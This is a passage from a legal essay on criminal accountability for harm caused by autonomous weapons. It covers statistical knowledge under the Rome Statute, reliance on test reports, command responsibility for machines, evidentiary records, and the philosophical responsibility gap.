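A general who orders 200 launches can be almost sure that at least one will go wrong, but can't predict which one. Whether that knowledge satisfies Article 30 depends on whether a court considers the launches together or one at a time. No international court has decided this for an autonomous weapon.

The argument for looking at them together starts with a rocket that releases 200 submunitions, each with an independent 2% chance of hitting a civilian. Before firing, the gunner knows that the rocket will almost certainly hit at least one civilian. It would be odd if pressing a button 200 times instead of once meant that the gunner lacked that knowledge. The general also doesn't need to know who the victim will be. Greipl notes that someone who fires into a group without choosing a target intends to harm whoever is hit.

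In a 2012 article, the American criminal-law theorist Kenneth Simons distinguished knowing that a particular act will harm someone from statistical knowledge, which is knowing that a large activity will very probably harm someone at some point. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that some workers will die, but nobody thinks its directors knowingly killed them. Simons argues that people who act with statistical knowledge are usually much less blameworthy, and often not blameworthy at all, because repeating a small, justified risk doesn't make it unjustified.

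The wording of Article 30 is another reason for caution. It refers to awareness of "a consequence", which a prosecutor must connect to the accused's conduct. If the 73rd munition kills the tanker driver, the chance of a wrong engagement when the lieutenant launched it was 2%. The ICC's 2009 decision states that one isolated act can amount to a war crime, so a court may at least examine a single launch. However, the judges were answering a defence claim that the crimes were minor, and they did not settle how to count launches.

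Dividing the launches among several people can also change who is nearly certain that a wrong engagement will occur. If ten lieutenants launch 20 munitions each, the chance of at least one wrong engagement is 33% among each lieutenant's launches and 98% among the 200 the general ordered. The difference is partly justified, because the general made the decision that created the larger risk. But if ten generals had independently ordered 20 launches each, none of them would have been nearly certain, although the civilians on the road would have been in just as much danger.

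The best place to draw the line is probably the individual attack. A commander who relies on the combined advantage of 200 strikes in one finite attack, as the ICRC allows, should also answer for the combined harm he or she foresaw. Simons's objection is much stronger if the 200 launches take place over a year, in different places and for different reasons, because each launch then involves a new decision, and the commander may have good reasons for each one.

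Even near-certainty of harm doesn't by itself make an attack criminal. Suppose the 200 munitions destroy 196 launchers and four tankers, killing four drivers. It would be hard to call four deaths clearly excessive relative to that military advantage, even if the general had been certain of them. On the crowded road, ten munitions would hit an average of about five civilian trucks, and the chance of hitting at least one would be about 99.9% if the strikes were independent. A court could much more easily find in that case that the commander knew civilians would be hit and that the attack was unlawful.

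The 98% figure also rests on the assumptions that every wrong engagement harms a civilian and that errors are independent. A defence lawyer would attack both. If half of the wrong engagements hit wrecks or empty ground, the chance that at least one of the 200 launches harms a civilian falls to 87%. If a shared cause makes all 200 munitions fail together or not at all, the chance of any wrong engagement is only 2%. A prosecutor would need an engineer to explain how the errors cluster, and evidence that the general knew this.

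A commander's knowledge may also change during the campaign. If the first 50 launches hit three tankers at the same bend in a road, a commander who reads the reports and orders another launch there knows much more than the 2% average. A prosecutor could rely on that knowledge instead of statistics about the weapon.

### Trusting the test report

Suppose instead that a test report lists the weapon's wrong-engagement rate as 0.1%, but the true rate on this road is 40% because the test fleet had no tankers of the local type. The lieutenant believes the report and launches. Under Article 32, reproduced by Public.Law, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it "negates the mental element required by the crime".

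This mistake would negate the mental element. The lieutenant thought a wrong engagement was very unlikely, and so neither meant to hit civilians nor regarded hitting them as virtually certain. Article 32 doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable. A lieutenant who read only the summary and overlooked a warning about tankers on the next page may have been careless, but that doesn't amount to knowledge. The state might still be responsible.

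Bo and colleagues think users are generally entitled to assume that people earlier in the chain acted in good faith, since no one person can know everything about a complex weapon. Experts disagree about how much users must find out for themselves. Some want users to understand the weapon's inner workings, while others think it is enough to know what effects it will have in the planned attack. The second view seems more realistic for a lieutenant, who would be unlikely to find the missing tankers by studying the seeker's parameters.

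Written limits can make this defence much harder. If legal reviewers approve a munition only for snow-free weather and the manual includes that limit, a user who launches it in a snowstorm has ignored a specific warning. Bo and colleagues say that departing from the authorised circumstances can help prove intent or knowledge. It would more easily prove recklessness, because a user who reads a warning about errors in snow usually doesn't learn from it that an error is virtually certain.

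A mistake about the law rarely removes criminal liability. If a commander knows that four in ten munitions will hit civilian tankers but believes the law allows this because the reviewers approved the weapon, the mistake is about the law, not about what the weapon will do. Article 32 accepts a mistake of law only if it negates the mental element or meets the statute's narrow rule on superior orders. The commander could still argue that he or she didn't judge the expected harm clearly excessive, since the crime of disproportionate attack requires that judgement.

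### Watching and not stopping it

An autonomous weapon can go wrong after a lawful launch. The Asser Institute's *New publication Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack military targets, such as tanks, that instead targets a bus full of civilians. An operator who sees this and does nothing, despite having a working abort button, knows what will happen. That knowledge makes the mental element easier to prove than at launch, but the prosecutor has to show that doing nothing can amount to the crime.

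Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions, so they left it out. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) adds that only crimes defined by a result seem to be possible to commit by omission. The ICC's crimes of attack are defined by conduct, so a failure to act may not be enough to commit them.

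A prosecutor could instead charge the operator with killing, because that crime requires a death. In Bemba's case, the ICC held that murder as a war crime in an internal conflict can be committed by omission, provided that the accused's conduct caused the death. The operator would still have a good answer to the charge if they had only four seconds to react, but not if they watched for two minutes with the button within reach.

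### Engineers and testers

Courts have convicted people who supplied the means for war crimes. In 1946, a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and Karl Weinbacher, who ran a firm that supplied poison gas to Auschwitz. Both men knew that the SS was using the gas to kill people. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. In both cases, the buyers had clearly committed crimes, and the suppliers knew enough about their actions to be held liable.

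An engineer who builds a defective seeker can be guilty of aiding and abetting only if the engineer helped someone else to commit a crime. If the lieutenant honestly relied on the test report, the lieutenant committed no war crime, so the engineer cannot have aided one.

The Rome Statute offers a way around this in extreme cases. Under Article 25, a person can commit a crime through another person, even if that person is innocent. Suppose an engineer secretly trains a seeker to attack ambulances and tells the army that it attacks only launchers. The lieutenant who launches the munition is then the engineer's instrument, and a court could treat the engineer as the main perpetrator. The prosecutor would have to show that the engineer controlled the crime, which would be easier if the engineer knew where and when the army would use the munition.

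#### Knowing about a defect

In a more realistic case, an engineer discovers that the weapon's seeker mistakes tankers for launchers and hides the test results to meet a delivery date. Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. This engineer wants to keep a contract and probably hopes that nobody will die, so the ICC could hardly convict the engineer of aiding and abetting. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the accomplice know the help would assist a crime. Even under that test, the prosecutor would have to prove that a user of the weapon committed a crime.

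The result might be different if the engineer told the commander, the commander replied that the tanker drivers were enemy civilians whose deaths would be welcome, and the engineer delivered the weapon anyway. The commander would then intend a crime, and the engineer would know it. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard, the engineer would probably be guilty of aiding and abetting if the commander then used the weapon against the drivers. At the ICC, the prosecutor would still need to prove the engineer's purpose or use the Article 25 rule on people who knowingly contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose.

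A tester who certifies a weapon without running the tests may be grossly negligent, but doesn't know what the tests would have shown. The ICC would therefore have a weaker case against this tester than against one who ran the tests and lied about the results. This gives testers a perverse incentive to test less thoroughly, which only duties to test and keep records can counter.

#### Years between the code and the crime

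An engineer may finish the code for a seeker years before the war in which an army uses it. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, and the ICC said in its 2009 decision that a perpetrator must be aware of the facts that establish the conflict. Someone who wrote the code in peacetime could not have been aware of a war that had not begun. This matters less for accomplices, because it is the crime they assist that must be linked to the conflict, and a person can assist a crime long before it happens. The prosecutor must still show what the engineer knew when helping, and an engineer who learns of a massacre afterwards doesn't become guilty of it.

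Software updates shorten this interval. If a company sends the army a new version every month, its engineers keep acting during the war, often with access to reports of recent strikes. An engineer who learned in March that the seeker was hitting tankers and sent out an April version with the same fault had very different knowledge from someone who finished the original code three years earlier.

#### Many hands

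A large team may build a weapon without any member knowing that it will attack tanker trucks. Suppose the person who collected the training pictures knew that they included no tanker trucks, but thought the army would use the weapon only against ships. The tester knew that the army planned to use it on roads, but assumed that the pictures included every common vehicle. Together they had enough information to foresee a tanker driver's death, but neither could have foreseen it alone. A criminal court can't add their knowledge together. The International Criminal Court can try only natural persons, so a prosecutor there can't charge the company instead.

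The defendant's seniority also matters. The British court that convicted Tesch and Weinbacher acquitted their employee Joachim Drosihn, a technician, after hearing that he had no influence over the supply of gas. A prosecutor today would probably look first at the person who approved the weapon's release, because that person had the authority to stop it and the best opportunity to ask what the training pictures had left out. Whether a superior is liable for failing to stop subordinates is a separate question.

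National courts can sometimes punish conduct that the ICC cannot. Bo and colleagues note that some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, and that others treat careless use of a weapon as a disciplinary or administrative offence. In some states, including the United States, ordinary laws on negligent killing may also apply. Soldiers are immune from ordinary criminal law for acts of war that comply with the law of armed conflict, but not for unlawful attacks. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the air-defence system that shot down Flight PS752 to 13 years in prison, and nine others to shorter terms.

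Negligence can also be hard to prove. Bo and colleagues warn that confusing controls, opaque software and too much trust in automation may keep users from noticing a danger. A court would then have to decide whether a reasonable lieutenant with the same training and screen would have noticed it. If not, the prosecutor would have a better case against whoever designed the screen or approved the training, provided national law punishes that kind of carelessness.

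## Can a commander answer for a machine as for a soldier?

A commander can be guilty of a war crime that they neither committed nor ordered. If a lieutenant deliberately sends munitions into a crowded market, and the colonel in charge should have known but did nothing, a court can convict both. Lawyers call this command responsibility. Justice in Conflict traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whose troops had killed civilians in the Philippines.

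The doctrine appeals to people who worry about autonomous weapons because its mental element is unusually low. On the ICC's leading view, to be convicted, the lieutenant must have wanted to hit civilians or been virtually certain of hitting them, but the colonel need only have been careless about finding out. If the law treated a munition as one of the colonel's soldiers, a court might convict the colonel for a wrong engagement that nobody intended.

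### What a prosecutor has to prove

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law of armed conflict, to prevent breaches and, where necessary, to suppress and report them. The ICRC applies this duty to everyone from top strategists to a corporal with a few soldiers. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach doesn't absolve superiors who knew of it, or had information from which they should have known, and didn't take all feasible measures against it.

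Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander who fails in this duty can be held criminally responsible. The article covers forces under a commander's "effective command and control" and those under "effective authority and control", a phrase that extends the rule to people who command in fact without holding the rank.

| What Article 28 requires | A soldier aims a munition at a bus | A munition mistakes a bus for a launcher |
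|---|---|---|
| Forces under the commander's effective control | The soldier belongs to them | The munition is equipment |
| A crime by those forces | Yes | None, if the soldier launched in good faith |
| The commander knew or should have known of the crime | Depends on the warning signs | There is no crime to know of |
| The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report it | Depends on what the commander did | The commander can ground the munition but can't have it tried |

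The crime must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, though ICC judges have disagreed about how strong the causal link must be. Civilian superiors, such as a manufacturer's managers, are harder to hold responsible. According to the text reproduced in CJAD's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*, they must have known of the crime or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" it.

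### Control over people

Effective control here means the material ability to prevent or punish crimes, or to refer them to an authority that can. The trial judges in Bemba's case considered whether a commander could issue orders and have them obeyed, discipline and remove people, and send forces into battle and withdraw them. A colonel 200 kilometres from the front who can't fly a drone has effective control over a lieutenant if the colonel can halt the launches and have the lieutenant arrested. Being able to steer the drone to within a metre of its target doesn't give a technician that control over the lieutenant.

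In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) make the fullest argument that a machine can be a subordinate. They write about software that selects and attacks targets in computer networks, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a loitering munition. A commander can give such a weapon instructions, restrict where and when it operates, monitor it, and replace or withdraw it. They think this resembles command over soldiers, who also make their own decisions within limits set by others.

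They are less sure about weapons that nobody can contact after launch. Their example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges from inside a network with no connection to the internet. If a weapon pursued a goal of its own, outside its orders, they would conclude that nobody had effective control of it. The analogy is therefore weakest for the most autonomous weapons, the ones people most want it to cover.

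Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, objects that commanders can restrict, replace or withdraw any weapon, even a howitzer, and that this doesn't make it a subordinate. Soldiers also bring common sense and a basic morality to their training, and they can fear punishment. Scrapping one munition doesn't deter others, and retraining a weapon only repairs it.

Spadaro adds that a commander who can't punish a weapon or refer it to a prosecutor can't have effective control over it. This goes a little too far, because a commander who can ground the weapon can still prevent harm. Buchan and Tsagourias also point out that the Bemba trial judges defined "repress" to include restraining, which a commander can do to a machine.

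### Can a machine commit the crime?

The need for an underlying crime is a bigger obstacle. If the lieutenant honestly believed the munition would hit only launchers, nobody had the mental element of a war crime, so there is no crime for the colonel to answer for.

Buchan and Tsagourias offer two answers to this problem. The first is that a weapon can have knowledge, since it senses its surroundings and its code anticipates the result of a strike. They prefer the second, which reads "crime" in Article 28 as only the wrongful act. They argue that a commander can be liable when a soldier with a mental impairment kills civilians, and even when nobody can identify the killers.

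These comparisons add little to the argument. Spadaro replies that a soldier's impairment is an exceptional excuse, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. A court that can't name the killers may still infer from the way they fired that they meant to kill civilians. The mental element is also especially important in crimes of attack. A shell aimed at a house does the same damage as one that drifts onto it, and often only the gunner's state of mind makes the first a crime. If damage alone were enough, commanders would face investigation for what their howitzers hit, whatever the gunners intended.

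The doctrine applies as usual when a person misuses the weapon. If a lieutenant, intending to kill bus passengers, loads a target profile that matches buses, the lieutenant commits the crime and the colonel may be liable for failing to stop it. The superior of a programmer who deliberately built the weapon to attack buses could be liable too, provided a court can convict the programmer of a war crime.

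Article 28 requires a guilty subordinate, which can protect a superior who is much more to blame. Suppose the colonel has read a test report showing that four in ten munitions will hit tankers on a certain road, and doesn't pass it on. The lieutenant launches in good faith and kills a driver. Because the colonel kept the lieutenant ignorant, the lieutenant has committed no crime, and the colonel can't be convicted under Article 28, where carelessness would have been enough. A prosecutor would have to charge the colonel directly and prove intent or near-certainty.

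### Digital subordinates

Some authors would change the doctrine to close this gap. Spadaro lists the American law professor Peter Margulies (2017) among those who propose adapting command responsibility to cover some wrongdoing by machines. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, also think the present theory will have to change.

The newest version of the comparison with soldiers comes from *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026), which argues that judges should treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" that commanders must train and supervise. Training here means testing and correcting the systems, and discipline would fall on the people behind them. The paper applies this mainly to Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that recommend targets, and would treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders as well.

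That last step removes most of what makes someone a commander. A procurement officer who chose the software can't order a battery to stop firing. Buchan and Tsagourias accept the analogy but would exclude manufacturers and developers on this ground, because courts have held that even strong influence over a force isn't effective control. They would include a programmer only in very exceptional cases of joint command.

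The analogy also seems unnecessary for systems that only recommend targets, because a person still decides to strike. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander whom the army had located with an experimental AI tool that analysed his calls. The strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. According to press reports they cite, officers approved it despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. If the attack was unlawful, a prosecutor would start with what those officers expected when they approved it, and treating the audio tool as their subordinate wouldn't help the case.

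The analogy would make a real difference for weapons that select their own targets, but it could also lead to unfair convictions. In a passage that Spadaro quotes, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls it unjust to convict commanders for actions of a weapon "that they can neither predict nor punish". Buchan and Tsagourias could answer that they would convict only commanders who had failed in a duty. Like the Yugoslavia tribunal in some cases, they see command responsibility as guilt for that failure rather than for the subordinate's crime.

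A new offence of careless weapons supervision is a reasonable idea. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible for "crimes" committed by "forces", and judges would have to stretch the meaning of both words to cover a munition. States that want to punish such carelessness could instead define the offence explicitly and set a fitting sentence.

### What should the commander have known?

Courts differ on how actively a commander must look for crimes by subordinates. The Yugoslavia tribunal held commanders responsible only if they had some information that gave them notice of the crimes. In the Bemba case, the ICC's pre-trial judges read "should have known" as requiring commanders to actively seek information, even if none had reached them. A colonel whose staff never forwarded reports of a lieutenant's attacks on buses might therefore escape conviction under the tribunal's test but not under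 the ICC's.

Buchan and Tsagourias think a reasonable commander would learn what an autonomous weapon can and can't do, and would not use it where nobody has tested it. Commanders couldn't use a lack of technical expertise as an excuse. They would have to question what the weapon reports about its targets, install updates that make it better at recognising civilians, and prevent automatic updates that might make it worse. They wouldn't have to inspect every line of code, and a commander who enquired properly and reached a reasonable but wrong conclusion would not be liable.

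Commanders should also compare the weapon's failures with its test report. Suppose the report gives a wrong-engagement rate of 0.1%, and three of the first 50 launches hit tankers by mistake. If launches are independent, the chance of seeing that many errors depends heavily on the true rate.

| Wrong engagements in 50 launches | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance if it is 2% |
|---|---|---|
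| At least one | 4.9% | 64% |
| At least two | 0.12% | 26% |
| At least three | 0.002% | 8% |

If the report is right, three errors are almost impossible, so a commander who has read it should suspect that it doesn't apply to this road or this software version. If the report had given an error rate of 2%, the number of errors alone would be less alarming, but three tankers hit at the same bend would still need explaining. In either case, someone has to count the errors and send the commander the figures.

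Spadaro thinks the first malfunction will often involve no crime, but that it puts both the operator and the commander on notice. The commander may then have to stop using the weapon until engineers fix it. But knowing that a weapon fails is different from knowing that a subordinate is about to commit a crime. If the lieutenant launches again at the same bend, hoping to miss the tankers, the ICC might still find no virtual certainty, and so no crime for which the colonel could be liable. The high standard for the person who launches therefore also protects the commander, even though the standard for commanders is lower.

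Human Rights Watch (2015), which campaigns for a ban, reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argued that even if the law treated these weapons as subordinates, commanders would escape liability in most cases, because liability requires that they knew, or had reason to know, of the unlawful act in time. This argument is convincing for a first, unforeseeable error but much less so for a repeated one, as with the fourth tanker.

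A new colonel who takes over the battery and learns of the earlier tanker strikes also has a duty to consider them before allowing another launch. International courts have generally refused to convict commanders for failing to punish crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with those rulings, but the colonel has this duty on either view.

### How much must a commander do?

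Bemba's appeal is the ICC's main decision on what counts as a reasonable measure. Trial judges convicted him as a commander in 2016 for crimes his militia had committed in the Central African Republic, and sentenced him to 18 years. According to ICC (2018), he had set up an inquiry that led to the trial of seven soldiers for minor pillaging, sent two further missions to gather evidence, and written to the UN's representative. The trial judges considered these measures grossly inadequate and thought he mainly wanted to protect the militia's image.

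In June 2018 the appeal judges overturned the conviction by three votes to two. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), the majority held that the trial judges had underestimated the difficulties of "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country", who depended on local authorities to investigate. A wish to protect his troops' reputation didn't make his measures less reasonable, and the judges couldn't blame him merely because inquiries he started achieved little. An independent inquiry "must be left to freely fulfil its mandate", according to the passage in Global Military Justice Reform's *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018).

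The two dissenting judges thought the majority had accepted Bemba's arguments uncritically, since he cited no investigation that he had tried and found impossible. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complains that the majority set the bar "quite low". Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that commanders could use distance to avoid their duties.

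That worry matters for weapons that armies launch from far away, but the ruling protects their commanders less than it might seem to. Distance made it harder for Bemba to question witnesses and collect evidence abroad. A distant colonel can still ground a munition with one order. A colonel who asks engineers to investigate the tanker strikes isn't at fault merely because they miss the defect. That might change if the colonel knew the engineers had no access to the munition's data and could have given it to them.

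The majority also rejected the trial judges' suggestion that Bemba should have moved his troops away from civilians, but only because the prosecution hadn't notified him of this allegation in the charges. A prosecutor who thinks a commander should have suspended a weapon would therefore be wise to say so in the charges.

### Answering for the launch itself

James Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued in 2021 that commanders are directly and individually accountable for every weapon they use, including those with AI. On this view, holding a commander accountable does not require finding a subordinate, so the machine's autonomy creates no gap. Commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) similarly treats AI as the latest of many technologies, such as long-range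 artillery, that have distanced those who use force from its victims without changing the moral structure of war.

This describes a commander's relationship to a munition better than the analogy with soldiers does. A soldier who murders a prisoner makes his own choice, and the commander answers for failing to prevent or punish the murder, whereas a munition hits a tanker because somebody decided to launch it on that road with that software.

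Accountability covers much more than guilt for a war crime. As Spadaro notes, Kraska's concept includes administrative and other non-judicial measures. A direct charge at the ICC still requires intent or virtual certainty, so Kraska's approach identifies who must answer without making a conviction any easier. That is the right result for a commander who took sensible precautions and had bad luck, but criminal law may be inadequate for one who ignored a test report.

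### Military discipline

Military discipline has a lower threshold than criminal law. Article 86, as reproduced by the ICRC, refers to superiors' "penal or disciplinary responsibility", and *Duty of commanders*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, stresses that commanders' duties extend further than their criminal liability. An army can reprimand or remove a colonel who allowed launches in snow against the manual, even if every munition happened to hit a launcher and no subordinate has been found guilty.

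Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, considers this kind of administrative accountability important and overlooked. It can also apply standards that are too vague for criminal law to use fairly. For example, a US-backed political declaration on military AI expects commanders to use "appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* takes this to mean a conscious decision for the particular context, informed by training and by knowledge of the system, the target and the surroundings. A disciplinary board could ask a colonel to explain such a decision without deciding whether it was a crime.

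A lower threshold also makes it easier to punish the wrong person, as the reprimand proposed for the Patriot tactical director in 2003 suggests. A fair inquiry would also examine any officers who received worrying test results but did not change the training.

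## Do technical records supply accountability, and what if nobody is at fault?

A disciplinary board that wants to know why a munition hit a tanker will ask for the records. Engineers would call the system accountable if its records are good enough. One entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, defines accountability as a property ensuring that the actions of an entity "may be traced uniquely to that entity". The 2023 standard ISO 25010 has almost the same definition, according to arc42, a software-quality website. The entity can be a program or a machine, so a system can meet this definition without identifying a person. Another NIST entry is closer to the legal meaning because it refers to tracing activities to individuals "who may then be held responsible". Even that entry covers only the tracing, and someone else has to hold those individuals responsible.

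Traceability covers more of the weapon's history. In Richard's summary, the panel described it as following an audit trail back through the data, the model's architecture and its training, and considered it a precondition for evaluating how a system fails. The British delegate pointed out, in the session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that traceability generally doesn't mean tracing a weapon to an accountable decision maker.

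### What a useful record holds

Suppose investigators obtain a full record of a strike on a tanker.

| What the record holds | What investigators can learn from it | What they must find out elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Software version and target profile | Which seeker and which profile produced the match | Whether anyone had tested that version on tankers |
| Sensor data before the strike | What the seeker detected | Why its training led it to treat this as a launcher |
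| Area, duration and other limits set | Whether the launch was within the manual's limits | What the user knew about traffic on the road |
| Alerts shown on the console | What the operator could have seen | Whether the operator noticed and understood them |
| Operator inputs | Which account gave each command | Who was using the account, and why they acted |
| Times of all these events | The order of events and the time available | Whether a reasonable operator would have reacted in time |

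The sensor data and the exact software version are most useful together. Engineers can replay the data through the same seeker and, if the software always gives the same output for the same input, reproduce the match. They can then edit the picture, for example by removing the tanker's ladder, to see which features the match depended on. They would learn much less from reading the code. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cites the observation that teams write programs with millions of lines and that no member of such a team knows the whole program.

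Small flaws can make a record useless on the point that matters most. Suppose the munition accepts an abort command until four seconds before impact, and the console's log puts the operator's command one second before that deadline. If the two clocks may differ by up to three seconds, the command came between four seconds before the deadline and two seconds after it. Investigators can't tell whether the operator reacted too slowly or the munition failed to act on a valid command. Similarly, if a crew shares one login, the log identifies the console but can't show who was using it.

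Engineers can protect a log against later changes, but according to course material from Tampere University, someone may have manipulated the entries before the log recorded them. If an enemy feeds a false position to the munition's navigation system, the log will preserve that false position.

### What a record can't prove

Justice in Conflict distinguishes causation, a factual chain of events, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to bear legal responsibility. The record of the tanker strike may prove that the lieutenant launched at 10:02, that the seeker reported a match at 10:14 and that nobody pressed the abort button. It can't prove that the lieutenant had a duty to check the road for tankers first, because that depends on the law, the orders and the manual.

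A technical record can't prove intent, although it may help. If the access log shows that a colonel opened the test report on tankers two days before the launch, a prosecutor has good evidence that the colonel knew about the problem. The defence can still argue that the colonel opened the file and read only the summary.

Good records don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. The US Navy had the Aegis recordings from the USS Vincennes, but Crootof notes that it never publicly punished anyone for shooting down the Iranian airliner. Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas the Navy's inquiry traced the error to the crew. People can disagree about what failed even when the event was well recorded.

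### Records that disappear or stay secret

A loitering munition normally destroys its memory when it hits something. Airliners carry recorders in armoured boxes, but a small munition has little room for one, and its warhead explodes close by. The munition could instead transmit data before impact. Sending a 50-kilobyte picture of the target over a 100-kilobit-per-second link takes four seconds, which might be feasible. But the transmission may reveal the munition's position, and an enemy may jam it.

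Much of the most useful evidence stays on the ground, so the strike doesn't destroy it. The army can keep a copy of the software, the target profile, the limits the user set, the test reports and the messages in which somebody raised a concern. These records are better evidence of fault than the last picture from the seeker because they show what people knew when they could still have decided differently.

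The state under suspicion usually holds these records. One speaker on Richard's panel accepted that armies can't disclose as much as civilian developers, but wanted military transparency to let specific institutions hold developers and users accountable. International courts have limited means of forcing disclosure. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ asked Britain for certain naval orders, Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. In the same judgment, the court let Britain rely more freely on inferences from circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of the waters where the mines lay. The tanker driver's country could argue for similar treatment where the other army has exclusive control of the data.

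The purpose of an investigation also affects what people will tell investigators. Under the international rules for civil aviation, accident investigators try to prevent the next accident and do not apportion blame. They protect witness statements and cockpit recordings, partly so people will speak openly. Criminal investigators try to establish guilt, and a suspect can refuse to answer. An engineer who had noticed the tanker errors might therefore explain them to a safety board but not to a prosecutor.

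An opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft calls for independent investigations of incidents involving AI weapons, modelled on aviation rules and with binding access to evidence. It also proposes that armies disclose algorithms for reviews after a strike. The proposal is sensible and would probably get faulty seekers grounded sooner. It would not necessarily lead to more convictions, because people would soon stop talking to a safety board that gave its interviews to prosecutors. Armies need separate safety and criminal inquiries, both with access to the technical data.

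### The responsibility gap

Even with complete records, honest investigators may conclude that everyone involved did their job properly. Some philosophers think autonomous machines will often produce this result, which they consider a new moral problem and call the responsibility gap.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general. It runs roughly as follows.

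1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
2. Control requires people to know the relevant facts and to be able to choose freely between alternatives in light of them.
3. Makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, so they lack this control.
4. Therefore it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm these machines do.

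Matthias explains that an operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning machine's behavior doesn't stay within what the manual describes. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could prove that the lift's average performance would improve, but couldn't have predicted this delay.

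In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applies a similar argument to war and draws a stronger conclusion. He imagines a robot aircraft that, for reasons of its own, deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons.

1. It is ethical to use a type of weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible, because a truly autonomous weapon can make choices they neither control nor predict.
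3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influence the weapon's choices but don't determine them.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because punishment requires suffering, and the weapon can't suffer in a way that matters morally.
5. Therefore it is unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the opening premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for killing people, he writes, we treat those people like vermin. He also writes that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for the deaths and why they happened. He allows for accidents in which nobody is to blame, but objects to weapons that typically have this result.

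Sparrow uses "autonomous" for a weapon that acts on something like its own beliefs and values, which is much more than selecting and engaging targets without further intervention. He considers the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007 comparable to long-range artillery, for which the officer who orders the fire remains responsible. His argument therefore doesn't apply to a radar-hunting munition. Whether it applies to a munition that learns in the field is less clear, since unpredictability alone doesn't amount to autonomy in his sense. Matthias's argument applies more easily to a munition that learns, because it requires only that the machine learns and that nobody can predict the result.

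#### Somebody decided to launch

One reply is that people are responsible for the decision to use the weapon, even if they can't predict each strike. Matthias anticipates this reply and argues that even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible for one. He is right that knowing the error rate doesn't give anyone control over the next strike. But a commander who knows it can control how much risk to impose on the people along a road, and we commonly hold people responsible for imposing risks. For example, a driver who speeds past a school is at fault even without knowing which child might step out.

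Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports this reply more than it supports his own argument. He argues that children are autonomous enough that their commanders don't control them, yet too immature to be responsible, so nobody is responsible for the deaths they cause. But the law does hold someone responsible for sending them to fight. In 2012 the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga of enlisting and conscripting children under 15 and using them to fight, without having to decide who was to blame for each killing. A state could similarly punish an officer for launching a weapon whose behavior nobody can predict.

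Even if this reply is right, sometimes nobody is to blame for a death. If the commander took a small, justified risk and the munition killed the tanker driver anyway, the commander is responsible for the decision, but it was the right one. The same is true when a gunner fires carefully and a shell drifts onto a house, so this gap in blame is older than autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons could still widen it if armies use them often in places where nobody knows the risk well.

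#### Many people share it

Another reply is to examine everyone who contributed. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that errors by autonomous weapons probably result from linked human and machine errors, so accountability should cover the entire system of people and technology. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* (2024) similarly describes each person, decision and technology leading to a use of force as a point where accountability can succeed or fail.

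The case for sharing responsibility is convincing when several people made small mistakes. Investigators who examine only the lieutenant would miss the programme manager who cancelled a test and the officer who cut the training by a week. But there is no individual fault to share if everyone acted reasonably on what they knew, as in the earlier case of the training pictures without tankers. The fault then lies in how the organisation passed on information, and the army or the state is a better defendant than any one engineer.

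#### Someone accepts it in advance

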